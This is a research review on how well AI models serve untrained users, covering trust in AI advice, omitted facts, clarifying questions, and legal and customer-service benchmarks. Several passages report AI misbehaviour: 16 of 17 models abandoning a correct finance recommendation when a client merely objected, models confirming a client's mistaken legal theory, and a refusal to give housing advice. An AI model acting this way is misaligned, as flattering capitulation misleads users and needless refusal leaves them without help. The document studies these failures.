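People who understand the answer may still reject it. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials. People followed correct advice 67.8% of the time in one condition and 77.4% in another with a richer interface, so the 70% in the worked example is realistic for at least some tasks. They overrode wrong advice 43.8% and 35.4% of the time, respectively. The richer interface made people more willing to follow the AI but no better at telling when it was wrong. Across the experiment, about two-thirds of the advice people overrode was correct.

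People struggle to tell right advice from wrong partly because they rarely find out which it was. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that was always right persuaded them 67% of the time and one that was always wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the two assistants were about equally persuasive, at 38% and 48% respectively.

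These figures probably overstate how helpless people are, because Jones and colleagues chose questions that people found hard, and few ordinary chatbots are made to argue for falsehoods. But someone with a legal or medical problem often waits weeks to learn whether the advice was good, if they ever find out.

The wording of an answer gives untrained users little help in judging whether it is correct. Sadi and colleagues found that 75.3% of the models' wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. The models hedged wrong guesses at a missing name only slightly more often than other mistakes, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

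Some evidence is more favourable to laypeople. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, asked 115 people to rate 15 written exchanges in which a chatbot gave medical advice. Between 62% and 87% of them judged each accurate reply to be accurate, while 11–36% judged each inaccurate reply to be accurate. People could often spot the bad advice, although more than a third accepted a wrong answer about headaches with disturbed vision. The study's main weakness is that Denecke and Gabarron decided which replies were accurate without a clinician's review. An earlier study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), found that readers rated low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. The two results are compatible if some mistakes are much more obvious than others.

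Expertise helps people judge AI advice, but less than one might expect. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, people recruited online were wrong 75.5% of the time when a bare suggestion from the AI was wrong, compared with 66.0% for trained tutors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. Physicians who were initially wrong adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time, and those who were initially right resisted wrong advice 64.6% of the time. When the advice came with a supporting citation, adoption of correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but resistance to wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%.

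A model can also give the right answer and then withdraw it when the user objects. In one of the finance cases that Deng and colleagues used, a sceptical client challenged the recommendation without offering new facts. Of the 17 models that had first given the answer experts preferred, 16 withdrew it.

### Locating the loss by substitution

Testers can find the weak step by replacing one part of a failed conversation and keeping the rest the same. If the outcome improves, that part contributed to the failure.

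| Substitution | What an improvement suggests |
|---|---|
| Add the missing fact to the conversation and let the model answer again | The model could use the fact but never received it |
| Put everything the user wrote into a single message | The model had the facts but lost track of them |
| Give an expert the same transcript and ask for an answer | The facts were there, and the model failed to use them |
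| Let an expert question the same person in the model's place | The person could have supplied more if asked |
| Show the model's last reply to a new reader and ask what they would do | The advice was clear, and the first user misread or rejected it |

*Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) describes a test of this sort on benchmark questions, some of which were underspecified. The share of underspecified questions ranged from about 16% in one widely used set to over 50% in another. When the researchers filled in the missing details without changing the answers, the models' scores rose. Many errors that would have looked like gaps in the models' knowledge had therefore come from incomplete questions.

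A substitution can mislead. If the tester adds the missing fact in a doctor's words, the answer may improve because of the wording, so the fact should be phrased as the patient would have put it. Models give different answers on different runs, so the tester also needs to rerun the unchanged conversation for comparison. An expert reading a transcript can guess the right answer by luck, so it helps to also ask the expert what information is still missing.

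Part of the gap can't be attributed to the model or the user alone, because some cases have both faults. In the worked example, supplying the fact every time raises the score by 13.8 points, and having everyone follow right answers raises it by 22.6. Doing both closes the whole gap of 42.3 points, which is 5.9 more than the sum of the separate gains. The extra points come from cases where the model went wrong because it lacked the fact and the person would have ignored a right answer anyway, so neither repair alone solves them.

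### A short instruction and what it missed

Hua and colleagues tested how models handle first contact with a patient, with and without a short added instruction. The four cases were the vomiting patient with diabetes, a 60-year-old with upper abdominal pain, a young adult with chest pain, and someone with a swollen calf after a long journey. Three models, chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, received the patients' messages in a fixed order. In one condition, they received only these messages. In the other, they also received a short instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice, correct risky plans, recommend a suitable level of care, and provide a summary for the patient to read to a clinician.

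In 9 of 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply without the instruction gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. With the instruction, this happened in none of the 12. The instruction made the least difference in the chest-pain case, where the patient's opening message sounded alarming and all three models began with emergency warning signs even without it. The models wrote a summary for a clinician in none of the 12 conversations without the instruction and in 10 of the 12 with it, though the instruction explicitly asked for one.

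With a fixed script, the model receives the decisive facts whether or not it asks for them. Hua and colleagues therefore reran the vomiting and calf cases with a simulated patient who answered only what the model asked. The one exception was in the vomiting case, where the patient was due to mention the skipped insulin at a set point regardless. Before that point, diabetes came up in one of the three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it. In the calf case, the long journey came up in all six runs.

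The wording of the instruction may explain part of this. It told the models to establish the patient's age, the place, severity and timing of the symptom, and its danger signs, but it didn't mention existing illnesses or regular medicines. A model could follow it closely and never ask about diabetes. Models also seem to overlook past illness more generally. *AIPatient Arena* (2026) reports that most models' main failing in questioning was omitting the patient's medical history, and that models also repeated questions the patient had already answered.

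The experiment is small, with one run per combination and no harmless cases to show whether the instruction causes needless questions or alarm. Giving advice before asking questions isn't always wrong, since a sick person may need some guidance straight away. Still, a tester who looked only at the first replies would have concluded that the instruction worked, which is a good reason to score whether the model asks questions before giving advice separately from whether it obtains the decisive fact.

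### Repairs, and the cost of asking too much

The simplest fix is to instruct the model to ask for missing information, but this can make it ask indiscriminately. When Zhang and colleagues gave a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model this instruction, it asked on 38.4% and 47.2% of the two kinds of incomplete query, up from about 2%, but also on 42.8% of the complete ones. The instruction made the model ask more often without making it much better at recognising when a question was needed. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, likewise found that models given such instructions either asked every time or asked questions too vague to recover the missing fact. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) reports that in an earlier test on MediQ, telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse.

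Training can teach a model when to ask. Zhang and colleagues first had a strong model propose several questions at each point in a conversation, and a simulated user who knew the full request answered them. They then scored each question roughly as

value = new facts obtained now + expected quality of the final answer − cost of further questions

and trained the Qwen model to prefer the questions that scored best. Afterwards it asked on 88.4% and 91.2% of incomplete queries but only 5.2% of complete ones. Li and colleagues use a related measure, which compares how probable the correct answer is with the user's reply and without it. A question that leaves this probability unchanged was not worth asking.

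These gains may not carry over fully to real users. The simulated user in Zhang and colleagues' test always cooperated and never changed its mind. When they tried the method on ambiguous questions from a different benchmark, the trained Qwen model asked for clarification on only 16.3% of them, and a second model trained the same way did so on 34.4%. Both had started at about 1%, so the training helped, but the models still answered most of the ambiguous questions without asking.

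When a user gives facts in pieces, the software around the model can repeat the earlier ones. Laban and Hayashi tried this with GPT-4o on four of their tasks. The model scored 93.0 when given the complete instruction and 59.1 when given one piece at a time. Repeating all the earlier pieces with every new message raised the lower score to 65.3, and restating them once at the end raised it to 76.6. The second method is hard to use in a real conversation because there is no way to know which message is the last. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) notes that later researchers have also reduced the loss by training models differently or by clearing the conversation at suitable moments.

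Users could do some of this themselves by starting a new chat and putting everything they have said into one message. However, most of the evidence for teaching users is indirect, and a person who doesn't know that the insulin matters will leave it out of that message too. Users seem able to learn how far to trust the answers, since people in Jones and colleagues' experiments did so within five conversations when they saw the correct answers, but what they learn could go out of date as soon as the model changes.

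The system could also fetch the person's records. In the worked example, suppose the records contain the decisive fact in half of the cases where the person doesn't volunteer it. The model then gets the fact 84.8% of the time, and the assisted score rises to 59.6%, nearly as high as when the model asks 90% of the time. Records would be particularly useful for past illnesses, which models often fail to ask about. They would show that the vomiting patient has diabetes but not that the patient skipped a dose last night, so the model would still have to ask. Giving the system access to medical or financial records also reduces the person's privacy. Zhang and colleagues point out that questions can do the same if a model learns to collect personal details that the answer doesn't require.

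The more immediate drawback of asking questions is that people give up. In the worked example, the gain from asking 90% of the time disappears if the extra questions drive away one user in seven. The simulated users in these training experiments could not lose patience as a person in pain might, so tests of a model that asks more questions need to count the people who leave as well as its correct answers.

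## Rewriting test questions as untrained people would ask them: evidence from law

The cheapest way to estimate how much a model depends on well-written questions is to rewrite an existing benchmark's questions as untrained people might ask them. Testers don't have to recruit participants, and they can compare each rewritten question with its original. Much recent work of this kind concerns law, where people often have no professional to phrase their questions for them. According to Lou and Shin, about three-quarters of the 20 million civil cases that reach American state courts each year involve at least one party without a lawyer. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) reports that the number of people bringing federal civil cases without a lawyer has risen by more than 50% since ChatGPT came out.

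A rewrite can keep every fact or leave some out. A tester could treat the tenancy question mentioned earlier in either way (the wording here is invented):

| Version | What the model reads | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A lease requires two months' written notice. The tenant gave written notice on 3 March and moved out on 10 April. Until what date does the tenant owe rent? | 3 May |
| Lay wording, same facts | my landlord is keeping my deposit!! i wrote to him on 3 march to say i was leaving and i was out by 10 april, left it spotless. ok the lease says 2 months notice in writing but my sister only ever gave one. when do i stop owing him rent | 3 May |
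| Lay wording, facts removed | my landlord is keeping my deposit!! i wrote to him in march to say i was leaving and i was out by 10 april, left it spotless. when do i stop owing him rent | It depends on the notice period and the date of the letter |

The version with the same facts has the same answer as the original, so any drop in the score comes from the wording. The version with facts removed needs a new answer key, because under the old one a model that sensibly asked about the lease would lose the mark and a model that guessed 3 May would get it.

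### Changing the words and keeping the facts

Lou and Shin of Yale Law School argue that legal benchmarks rely on curated input and therefore measure an upper bound on how well a model will serve people without lawyers. They call producing a curated question "lawyering" and answering it "legal reasoning", and they know of no legal benchmark that tests lawyering. They also predict that better reasoning by models could widen the gap between people with and without lawyers, because lawyers can supply the input a stronger model needs to perform well.

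An illustrative experiment gave 100 multiple-choice questions from LEXam, a benchmark built from law school exams, to three small OpenAI models: GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini. One test put a typo in every fourth, third or second word by dropping a letter, swapping two letters or substituting a neighbouring key. Another added blocks of 10 or 30 sentences about beautiful scenery before and after the question, or two such sentences between consecutive sentences of the question.

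Accuracy generally fell, but adding more typos did not always lower it further. The same change sometimes raised one model's accuracy and lowered another's, and the ranking of the models changed in every test. A model that gets half of 100 questions right has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so some of the changes in ranking may be due to chance. Lou and Shin offer the experiment as a starting point for discussion and draw no firm conclusions from it.

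The rewritten questions also don't read much like lay input. One asks which statements do not apply to the valuation of a property in the canton of Lucerne, and one of those statements is about what makes something a "simple agency contract". The version with typos begins "Based o the followung context, lease select ll statements taht do nt apply". This is a law-school question that an untrained person wouldn't ask, with or without typos. The rewritten questions also keep all the facts, so the experiment doesn't test the omissions that much of Lou and Shin's argument is about.

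In *Beyond Expert Benchmarks*, researchers imitated untrained users more closely. They wrote two lay versions of each scenario they took from LegalBench, a large collection of legal reasoning tasks. One version was calm and the other distressed. They did not change the instructions or the scoring. Of three frontier models, one was almost unaffected, while another did significantly worse the further the wording moved from an expert's. In some cases, the distressed version turned a wrong answer into a right one because the writer's emphasis happened to clarify the problem.

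If lay wording can raise a score, the score on the original question is not strictly an upper bound and is safer to treat as a reference point. The result also shows how hard it is to change only the tone. A rewrite that puts the decisive fact in capital letters also reveals which fact is decisive. Testers therefore need someone with legal training to check that each rewrite keeps all the facts without signaling which ones matter.

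### When the right answer becomes "it depends"

Removing facts from a question makes the replies harder to score, because a model can fail either by inventing an answer or by refusing to help. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) gives the example of a tenant who asks about a landlord's failure to repair the heating but doesn't mention where the home is. In one reply, the model states that tenants generally have 30 days to file a claim, a universal deadline with no legal basis. In another, it declines to give any legal advice about housing. The recommended reply explains that the deadline depends on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and the forum. The invented deadline fails three of the paper's five proposed checks and the refusal fails only one, so a tester who only counted failures would favour the refusal, even though it doesn't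 help the tenant.

Developers once encouraged such refusals. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* quotes the 2023 principles in which Anthropic told its chatbot to avoid appearing to give specific legal advice and to suggest asking a lawyer. In the 2026 version, Anthropic compares the chatbot to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Specific advice is more useful to most people, but it depends more on facts they may have left out.

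One way to score the model is to ask which facts it says are missing. Recall (R) is the share of the missing facts that the model names, and precision (P) is the share of the facts it names that really are missing. The F2 score combines them and gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

A question in *Thomson* (2026) concerns a goat that injured two farmhands, but leaves out which state's law applies and who owns the goat. A model that identifies only the state as missing has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F2 of 0.56. A model that identifies both missing facts, along with four that don't matter, scores 0.71. The measure is lenient towards models that ask about everything, on the reasoning that overlooking a fact does more harm than asking an unnecessary question.

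Even so, current models score poorly. For *InsufficiencyBench* (2026), practising attorneys annotated 58 legal queries, covering 24 American jurisdictions, and 144 versions with material facts removed. None of the ten frontier models tested scored above 0.46, and the median recall was 0.44. Some models hedged on everything, while others invented the missing facts without saying so. No model both qualified its answers to the incomplete queries and answered the complete ones directly. A tester could only discover this by including both kinds of query.

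The question's wording can also reveal that a fact is missing, which makes the task easier because the model doesn't have to detect the omission itself. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark of Canadian law, includes instructions for writing questions that lack a necessary fact. They forbid asking what "critical fact is missing" and recommend asking only whether a minister's direction is valid and enforceable against a man named Arthur.

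Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, applied fact removal to decisions about unemployment benefits. Working with Colorado's labour department, they wrote cases in which the claimant was clearly eligible, clearly ineligible, or impossible to judge without another fact. In one, a worker resigned after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour. Under the state's guidance, officials should consider whether the cut applied to everyone in the same class of job, but the case doesn't include that fact.

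Four leading AI systems had the relevant statutes and official guidance to consult, yet on average they were right in only 15% of the cases that lacked a necessary fact. They usually announced a decision anyway. More elaborate prompts, including explicit advice to withhold judgement when information was missing, made the systems hold back on clear cases as well. Afane and colleagues got better results by making the system list the legal requirements R, compare them with the facts F, and collect the unsupported ones:

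G = {r ∈ R : F does not adequately support r}

The system decides a case only if no required information is missing. Otherwise, it reports what is missing. This raised accuracy across all cases to 89%. The method relies on an official guide that lists what must be known. Such a guide is a great help in benefits law but may not exist for a dispute between neighbours.

### LexPilot

One such quarrel comes from a set of Chinese consultations. After a neighbour's sheep ate a farmer's crops, the farmer took one of her sheep in retaliation. The police mediated and both sides signed a document. Days later the neighbour carried off 500 bundles of the farmer's cornstalks, and the farmer wanted to know whether to sue for their value, 4,500 yuan. The reply from the model Kimi-K2.5 was "Yes, you can absolutely sue her", with no earlier question about the document's terms, which might have given the neighbour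 the cornstalks.

In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a pilot study to see what untrained people leave out when they consult a legal assistant. They recruited 16 undergraduates, half of them law students. For each of 50 real civil cases, a student read the claims and facts for two minutes, then wrote to a legal assistant from memory as the plaintiff. Two legal experts had already marked two key details in each case. The law students included 86.6% of these details and the other students 68.1%, although their messages were of similar length. At least one key detail was missing from 21% of the law students' messages and 44% of the other students'.

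Only eight people wrote each half of the pilot's 800 consultations, so one or two unusually careful or careless students could shift the result. The pilot also tested memory as well as judgement, and law students may have remembered more because the material made more sense to them. A real plaintiff has lived through the dispute and won't forget the main events after two minutes, but must sort through far more irrelevant detail than a court's summary contains.

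Only 4.2–7.3% of the three models' replies to the incomplete consultations explicitly stated that information was missing. That figure understates how well the models did, because another 27.4–34.7% of replies gave advice that covered the different possibilities, such as who owes a worker's wages if the boss hired him and who owes them if the foreman did. Counting such replies as adequate raises GPT-5.4's rate from 7.3% to 39.0%. Premature verdicts still made up 34.4–41.3% of the replies.

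The benchmark uses 432 judgments from Chinese courts, spread evenly over 36 kinds of civil dispute. For each judgment, a language model wrote two consultations with the same number of turns, one complete and one missing the details the dispute depends on. The two experts checked every pair and removed any remaining clue from the incomplete version that would have allowed a firm conclusion. The model being tested then predicts whether the court supported, partially supported or dismissed each of the plaintiffs' 657 claims.

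Ten models made these predictions in three conditions. They answered the incomplete consultation directly, answered it after putting up to three questions to a simulated user, or answered the complete consultation. The score is a quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ proportional to (i − j)²

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often the model predicted verdict i when the court reached verdict j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance. Perfect prediction scores 1 and chance scores 0. Predicting "supported" for a dismissed claim carries four times the penalty of predicting "partially supported".

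| Model | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, after questions | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |
| MiniMax M3 | 0.381 | 0.369 | 0.518 |
| Average of all ten | 0.350 | 0.390 | 0.510 |

After asking questions, the models had a kappa 23.84% lower on average than with the complete consultation. This is a relative fall, so it does not mean that they got 24% more cases wrong. Asking questions recovered only about a quarter of the kappa lost to the omissions. Even with complete information, the best model reached a kappa of only 0.646, probably in part because a court's decision is hard to predict from one side's account.

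The quality of the questions made a large difference. In a further test, Zhang, Li and colleagues constructed conversations in which the questions brought out either all the missing facts or none of them. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.557 after the useful questions, 0.386 after the useless ones, and 0.431 when it asked nothing. The other two models in this test showed the same pattern. A model that asks the wrong questions can therefore score lower than one that answers without asking any. Even useful questions did not raise the score to 0.646. Facts also emerge gradually in the complete consultations, so the order of the facts is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

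The models also struggled to tell when to stop asking. Claude Opus 5 recognised 83.6% of the incomplete consultations but treated 38.7% of the complete ones as incomplete. The instructions favoured asking because the researchers considered a premature verdict the worse mistake. When the researchers told the models that something was missing and gave them two attempts to ask about it, Claude asked at least one suitable question in 74.2% of cases. The three strongest models had the most trouble with disputes over amounts of money, where the missing facts tend to be scattered figures.

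LexPilot's best feature is that it compares complete and incomplete versions of the same dispute, which isolates the effect of the missing facts. It does not show how often people omit those facts, because every incomplete consultation lacks a decisive detail by design, whereas more than half of the lay consultations in the pilot lacked none. The dialogues are also synthetic, and the simulated user normally answers any relevant question accurately. Claude's score after asking questions fell from 0.518 to 0.478 when the simulated user was vague at first, and to 0.450 when the user first gave incomplete or mistaken information and then corrected it, which a real client might never do.

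### Clients with the wrong theory

Rewriters can also add the client's mistaken beliefs, which the expert's version left out. The tenant's remark about a sister who gave one month's notice is a mild example. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around such beliefs. For 461 Chinese and American cases, legal experts wrote each fact twice, once as the client sees it and once as the court found it. The two accounts conflicted for about two-thirds of the facts. The model being tested interviews a simulated client, which speaks from the client's version of the facts, for up to ten turns. The model then writes a legal memo.

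The strongest of 26 models, GPT-5.5, asked 57.6% of the follow-up questions that the experts considered necessary and resolved 54.1% of the legal issues. In one typical failure, a model accepts the client's legal theory, asks questions meant to confirm it, and presents it in the memo as a sound conclusion. Clients who deferred to the model or were reluctant to talk may need the most guidance, but models did worse with them than with cooperative clients.

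To calculate an interaction gap from these scores, a tester would also need each model's score on the same memos with the court's facts supplied, since some issues may have gone unresolved because the law is difficult. The separate marks still help locate the problem. GLM-5.1 included 76.6% of the facts in its memos but asked only 36.0% of the necessary questions, so it often repeated the client's claims without checking them.

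### What people send

All these rewrites depend on a researcher's idea of how laypeople ask for legal help. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (Kuk and Harasta, 2025) studied real requests to a free GPT-4 service that the Czech organisation Frank Bold ran in the summer of 2023. In under three months, 1,252 people sent 3,847 relevant queries. The median query was 117 characters long, roughly one sentence, and some queries were a single word such as "rent" or "divorce". GPT-4o classified 70.05% of the queries as containing no facts about the user's situation.

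About 65% of the users' queries sought information about the law, which often doesn't depend on the user's circumstances. Someone can ask what an easement is, for example, without giving any facts. The 70% of queries that contained no facts were therefore not all underspecified. The remaining 1,349 queries sought advice on what to do. Only 1,153 queries of any kind contained facts, so at least 196 of the requests for advice (15%) contained none, and the true share could be much higher. Nobody checked GPT-4o's classifications, and the service answered each query once with no chance to follow up, which may have encouraged people to treat it like a search engine.

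A minority of users had the opposite problem and included anything that might conceivably be relevant. Kuk and Harasta describe the amount of personal detail as "staggering" and suspect that these users feared leaving out something essential. A benchmark that only shortens its questions or pads them with irrelevant details would not reproduce this problem, because the model would not have to pick out the decisive fact from many related ones.

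More recent conversations cover a wider range of tasks. *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, describes a survey the charity ran with the Administrative Fairness Lab. Among 1,428 people with a recent legal dispute, 233 had used a chatbot for help with it, and 77 of them shared their conversations. Many wanted a complaint letter drafted or improved, and others wanted reassurance. One person pasted in an email from their own lawyer and asked for it in "normal person language", and another, facing a bailiff, wanted a script for the phone call.

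The 77 conversations are not a representative sample, because people chose which chats to share, but they suggest that tests that ask a model to predict verdicts or choose among four statements about agency contracts cover only part of what people want. Lay users also do not always supply lay input, since someone who pastes in a lawyer's email gives the model an expert's selection of the facts. Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. Chatbot users consulted 3.7 sources on average, including friends, search engines and advice services, any of which might supply a missing fact or catch a mistake.

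Lawyers' own writing is an imperfect standard for these comparisons. In the mock court experiment *Tighten, Cull and Focus* (2022), retired judges assessed some of the claims without knowing who had written them. Laypeople's claims were worse overall. They showed confusion about corporate responsibility and sometimes mentioned a relevant fact without making clear why it mattered. But some lawyers wrote claims so complicated that they would have cost too much to pursue. A test that rewards models for turning lay accounts into lawyerly ones could also reward this excessive complexity.

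Real consultations also take longer than most tests allow. *LeCoDe* (2025) contains 3,696 legal consultations with 110,008 turns of dialogue, or about 30 turns each. LexPilot's models had three rounds of questions, and DLawBench's had ten turns. Longer interviews might recover more of the missing facts if people stay to the end.

### Whether people end up better off

None of these studies shows whether laypeople handle legal problems better with a model than without one. There appears to be no published trial that assigns some laypeople to use a model and compares their answers with those of laypeople working without one. The evidence from law is therefore mostly about inputs, and both the assisted score and uplift are unknown.

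*Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people would act on legal advice. In three experiments with 288 people in total, participants read ready-made advice from a lawyer or a language model. When they did not know the source, they were more willing to act on the model's advice. In a separate experiment, people could tell the two apart better than chance. Since the participants neither asked the questions nor had to solve the problems, their preference could help or harm them depending on whether the advice was right.

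The rise in self-represented cases is no substitute for an experiment either. Chatbots may be helping people bring good claims they would otherwise have dropped, or encouraging people like the farmer with the cornstalks to sue before anyone has read the document. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* cites anecdotes of people who used AI to understand the law and won, along with some disasters.

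## Replacing people with simulated users: evidence from customer and technical support

A rewritten question is written before the model replies, so it cannot show how the rest of the conversation would go. Many testers use a simulated user for that, like those that played clients in LexPilot and DLawBench. Customer service offers good evidence on how well simulated users replace people, because two research groups have had real people play the simulated user's part and compared the results.

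### How τ-bench scores a conversation

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested customer service agents on 115 tasks in an online shop and 50 at an airline. These agents are language models that can also act through software, for example by looking up an order or issuing a refund. The researchers worked at Sierra, which builds such agents.

GPT-4 plays the customer, following a script that gives the customer's identity, wishes and preferences. In one script, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The script describes her as "in debt and sad today, but very brief". GPT-4 writes her first message and then answers each of the agent's messages until it ends the conversation. The agent can read the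 shop's policy and search its database, but it has no access to the script.

The score ignores how the conversation sounded. It multiplies two values, each of which is 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The first is 1 if the shop's final database exactly matches the answer key. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain the information the customer needed. In Mei Davis's case, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else, and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Scoring this way is fast and objective, but an agent can still get full marks after breaking a rule in a way the database doesn't record, such as by issuing a return without first asking for confirmation.

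The method only works if each script has a single correct outcome. Yao and colleagues therefore wrote each script, ran an agent on it, looked for ambiguities in the conversation and revised it, repeating until they were sure none remained. This removed much of the vagueness a real customer might bring. The agent gets the facts a few at a time, but someone has already selected them and made sure they are sufficient, much as in curated input.

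Simulated users make it cheap to repeat a task, so Yao and colleagues also measured consistency. Their pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If it succeeded in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts scores 75% for one attempt and 15/28, or 54%, for two. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its chance of completing a task eight times in a row was only about 25%. The script and the database were the same every time, so small differences in what the two models wrote were enough to change the outcome.

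Some of the answer keys were wrong. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original airline tasks warns that 24 of the 50 have known faults in their grading or wording. Sierra has since corrected many tasks, which is one reason not to compare old scores with new ones.

### When the customer has to operate the phone

In the shop and airline tasks, only the agent can change anything, but in technical support the customer holds the broken device. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added telecom tasks in which the simulated user operates a mock phone through 30 software functions, half for checking its state and half for changing it. For example, the agent can enable roaming on the company's side, but only the user can turn off airplane mode.

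The researchers built these tasks by combining small faults. Each fault comes with functions that create it, functions that repair it, and a check on the result. For example, one function switches airplane mode on, another switches it off, and the check tests whether the phone has service. The combinations produced 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

Barres and colleagues then compared an agent that guides a simulated user with one that acts alone. The agent acting alone operates the phone itself and receives a ticket with a summary of the problem and the criteria for solving it. They report the success rates for guiding a user and the size of the drop from acting alone, which together give the approximate solo rates.

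| Model | Acting alone | Guiding a simulated user | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | about 52% | 34% | 18 points |
| o4-mini | about 67% | 42% | 25 points |

This drop resembles an interaction gap, except that the user is simulated. It has at least two causes. An agent acting alone has a well-written summary of the problem, and it doesn't depend on anyone else to carry out the steps. In a third condition, the agent received the full list of steps in advance but still had to talk the user through them. Both models did better than when they guided the user without the list, especially o4-mini, so working out what to do was part of the difficulty even when a user was present.

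Newer models have almost eliminated the drop on this test. Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* page lists a top score of 99.1% for guiding the simulated user. It has no scores for agents acting alone, but the top model could gain less than one point that way. That model, JT-35B-Flash, is not among the strongest in general, so the test no longer separates strong models from weaker ones.

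It is harder to say how much of the improvement would help a person with a broken phone. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, describes one test environment with instructions for the agent to ask the user to carry out actions on the phone instead of attempting them itself, and for the simulated user to carry out those actions instead of merely describing them. These instructions probably explain the higher telecom scores in that environment. If so, some failures on the telecom tasks came from confusion over who controlled which functions, a mistake that someone holding a phone is unlikely to make. The tasks have also been public since 2025, so newer models may have seen them in training.

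The mock phone made the simulated user more dependable. Annotators who read conversations with GPT-4.1 as the user found that it made a mistake in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the shop conversations and 16% of the telecom ones. The mistakes were bad enough to prevent success in 13%, 12% and 6% respectively. But the annotators mainly judged whether the simulated user followed its script and used the phone correctly. A real customer might change the wrong setting, or say "done" without having found the menu. Barres and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark does not explicitly model the difference in knowledge between an expert and a novice.

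The simulated user came in three versions. The "easy" customer was a 41-year-old office administrator with average technical skills. The "hard" one was a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered, finds step-by-step instructions confusing and offers information only when asked. The third had no described personality. Agents did better with the administrator than with the librarian, as one would expect, but with the third version they did no better than with the librarian, and sometimes worse. Each task had only one of the three versions, so differences between the tasks may explain some of this. The result is still a reason not to treat the default simulated user as an average customer.

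Typed simulations also leave out problems that arise on the telephone. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* simulated callers with accents, background noise and poor connections. Text models without step-by-step reasoning completed about 54% of tasks. Three commercial voice systems completed 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% in realistic conditions. In a common failure, the system misheard one letter of a name or email address and then could not confirm the caller's identity. These are a vendor's figures and the callers were artificial, but real callers also have trouble spelling names over a bad line.

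### Real people in the simulated user's place

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customers in all 165 τ-bench tasks. Three separate groups covered the full set. Each person read the customer's instructions and chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

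The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, up to 77.8% of the time. This may be because the models wrote differently from people. GPT-4o used polite expressions in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulated users also tended to give more information early in the conversation and to complain less.

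In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences and added that it did not remember the order number. With GPT-4o, the agent found the order immediately and finished in three turns. With the human participant, it took eight turns, because the agent hit an authentication error and had to ask again, and when it later asked which order the person meant, the person answered "I am not sure".

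Zhou and colleagues combine such differences into a User-Sim Index that runs from 0 to 100. It averages six parts:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 measure how closely the simulated user resembles people in its style and in how it gives information, asks for clarification, and reacts to errors. ECE, the expected calibration error, measures how much the agent's success with the simulated user differs from its success with people. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and average the absolute differences across levels, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. Eval measures how closely the simulated user's ratings of the agent match people's ratings.

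Each of the first four parts is an average of several comparisons. For a measure on which the simulated user has the value M and people have the value H, the score is

100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

Politeness is at 49.0% for GPT-4o and 15.3% for people, so the score is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. For very short messages, the score is 100 × 2.0 / 30.0, or about 7. Identical values would score 100.

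The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 76.0 across six component scores (45.1, 86.6, 74.5, 87.6, 88.1 and 74.3). People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared groups of them with one another, so even a perfect imitation would not be expected to reach 100.

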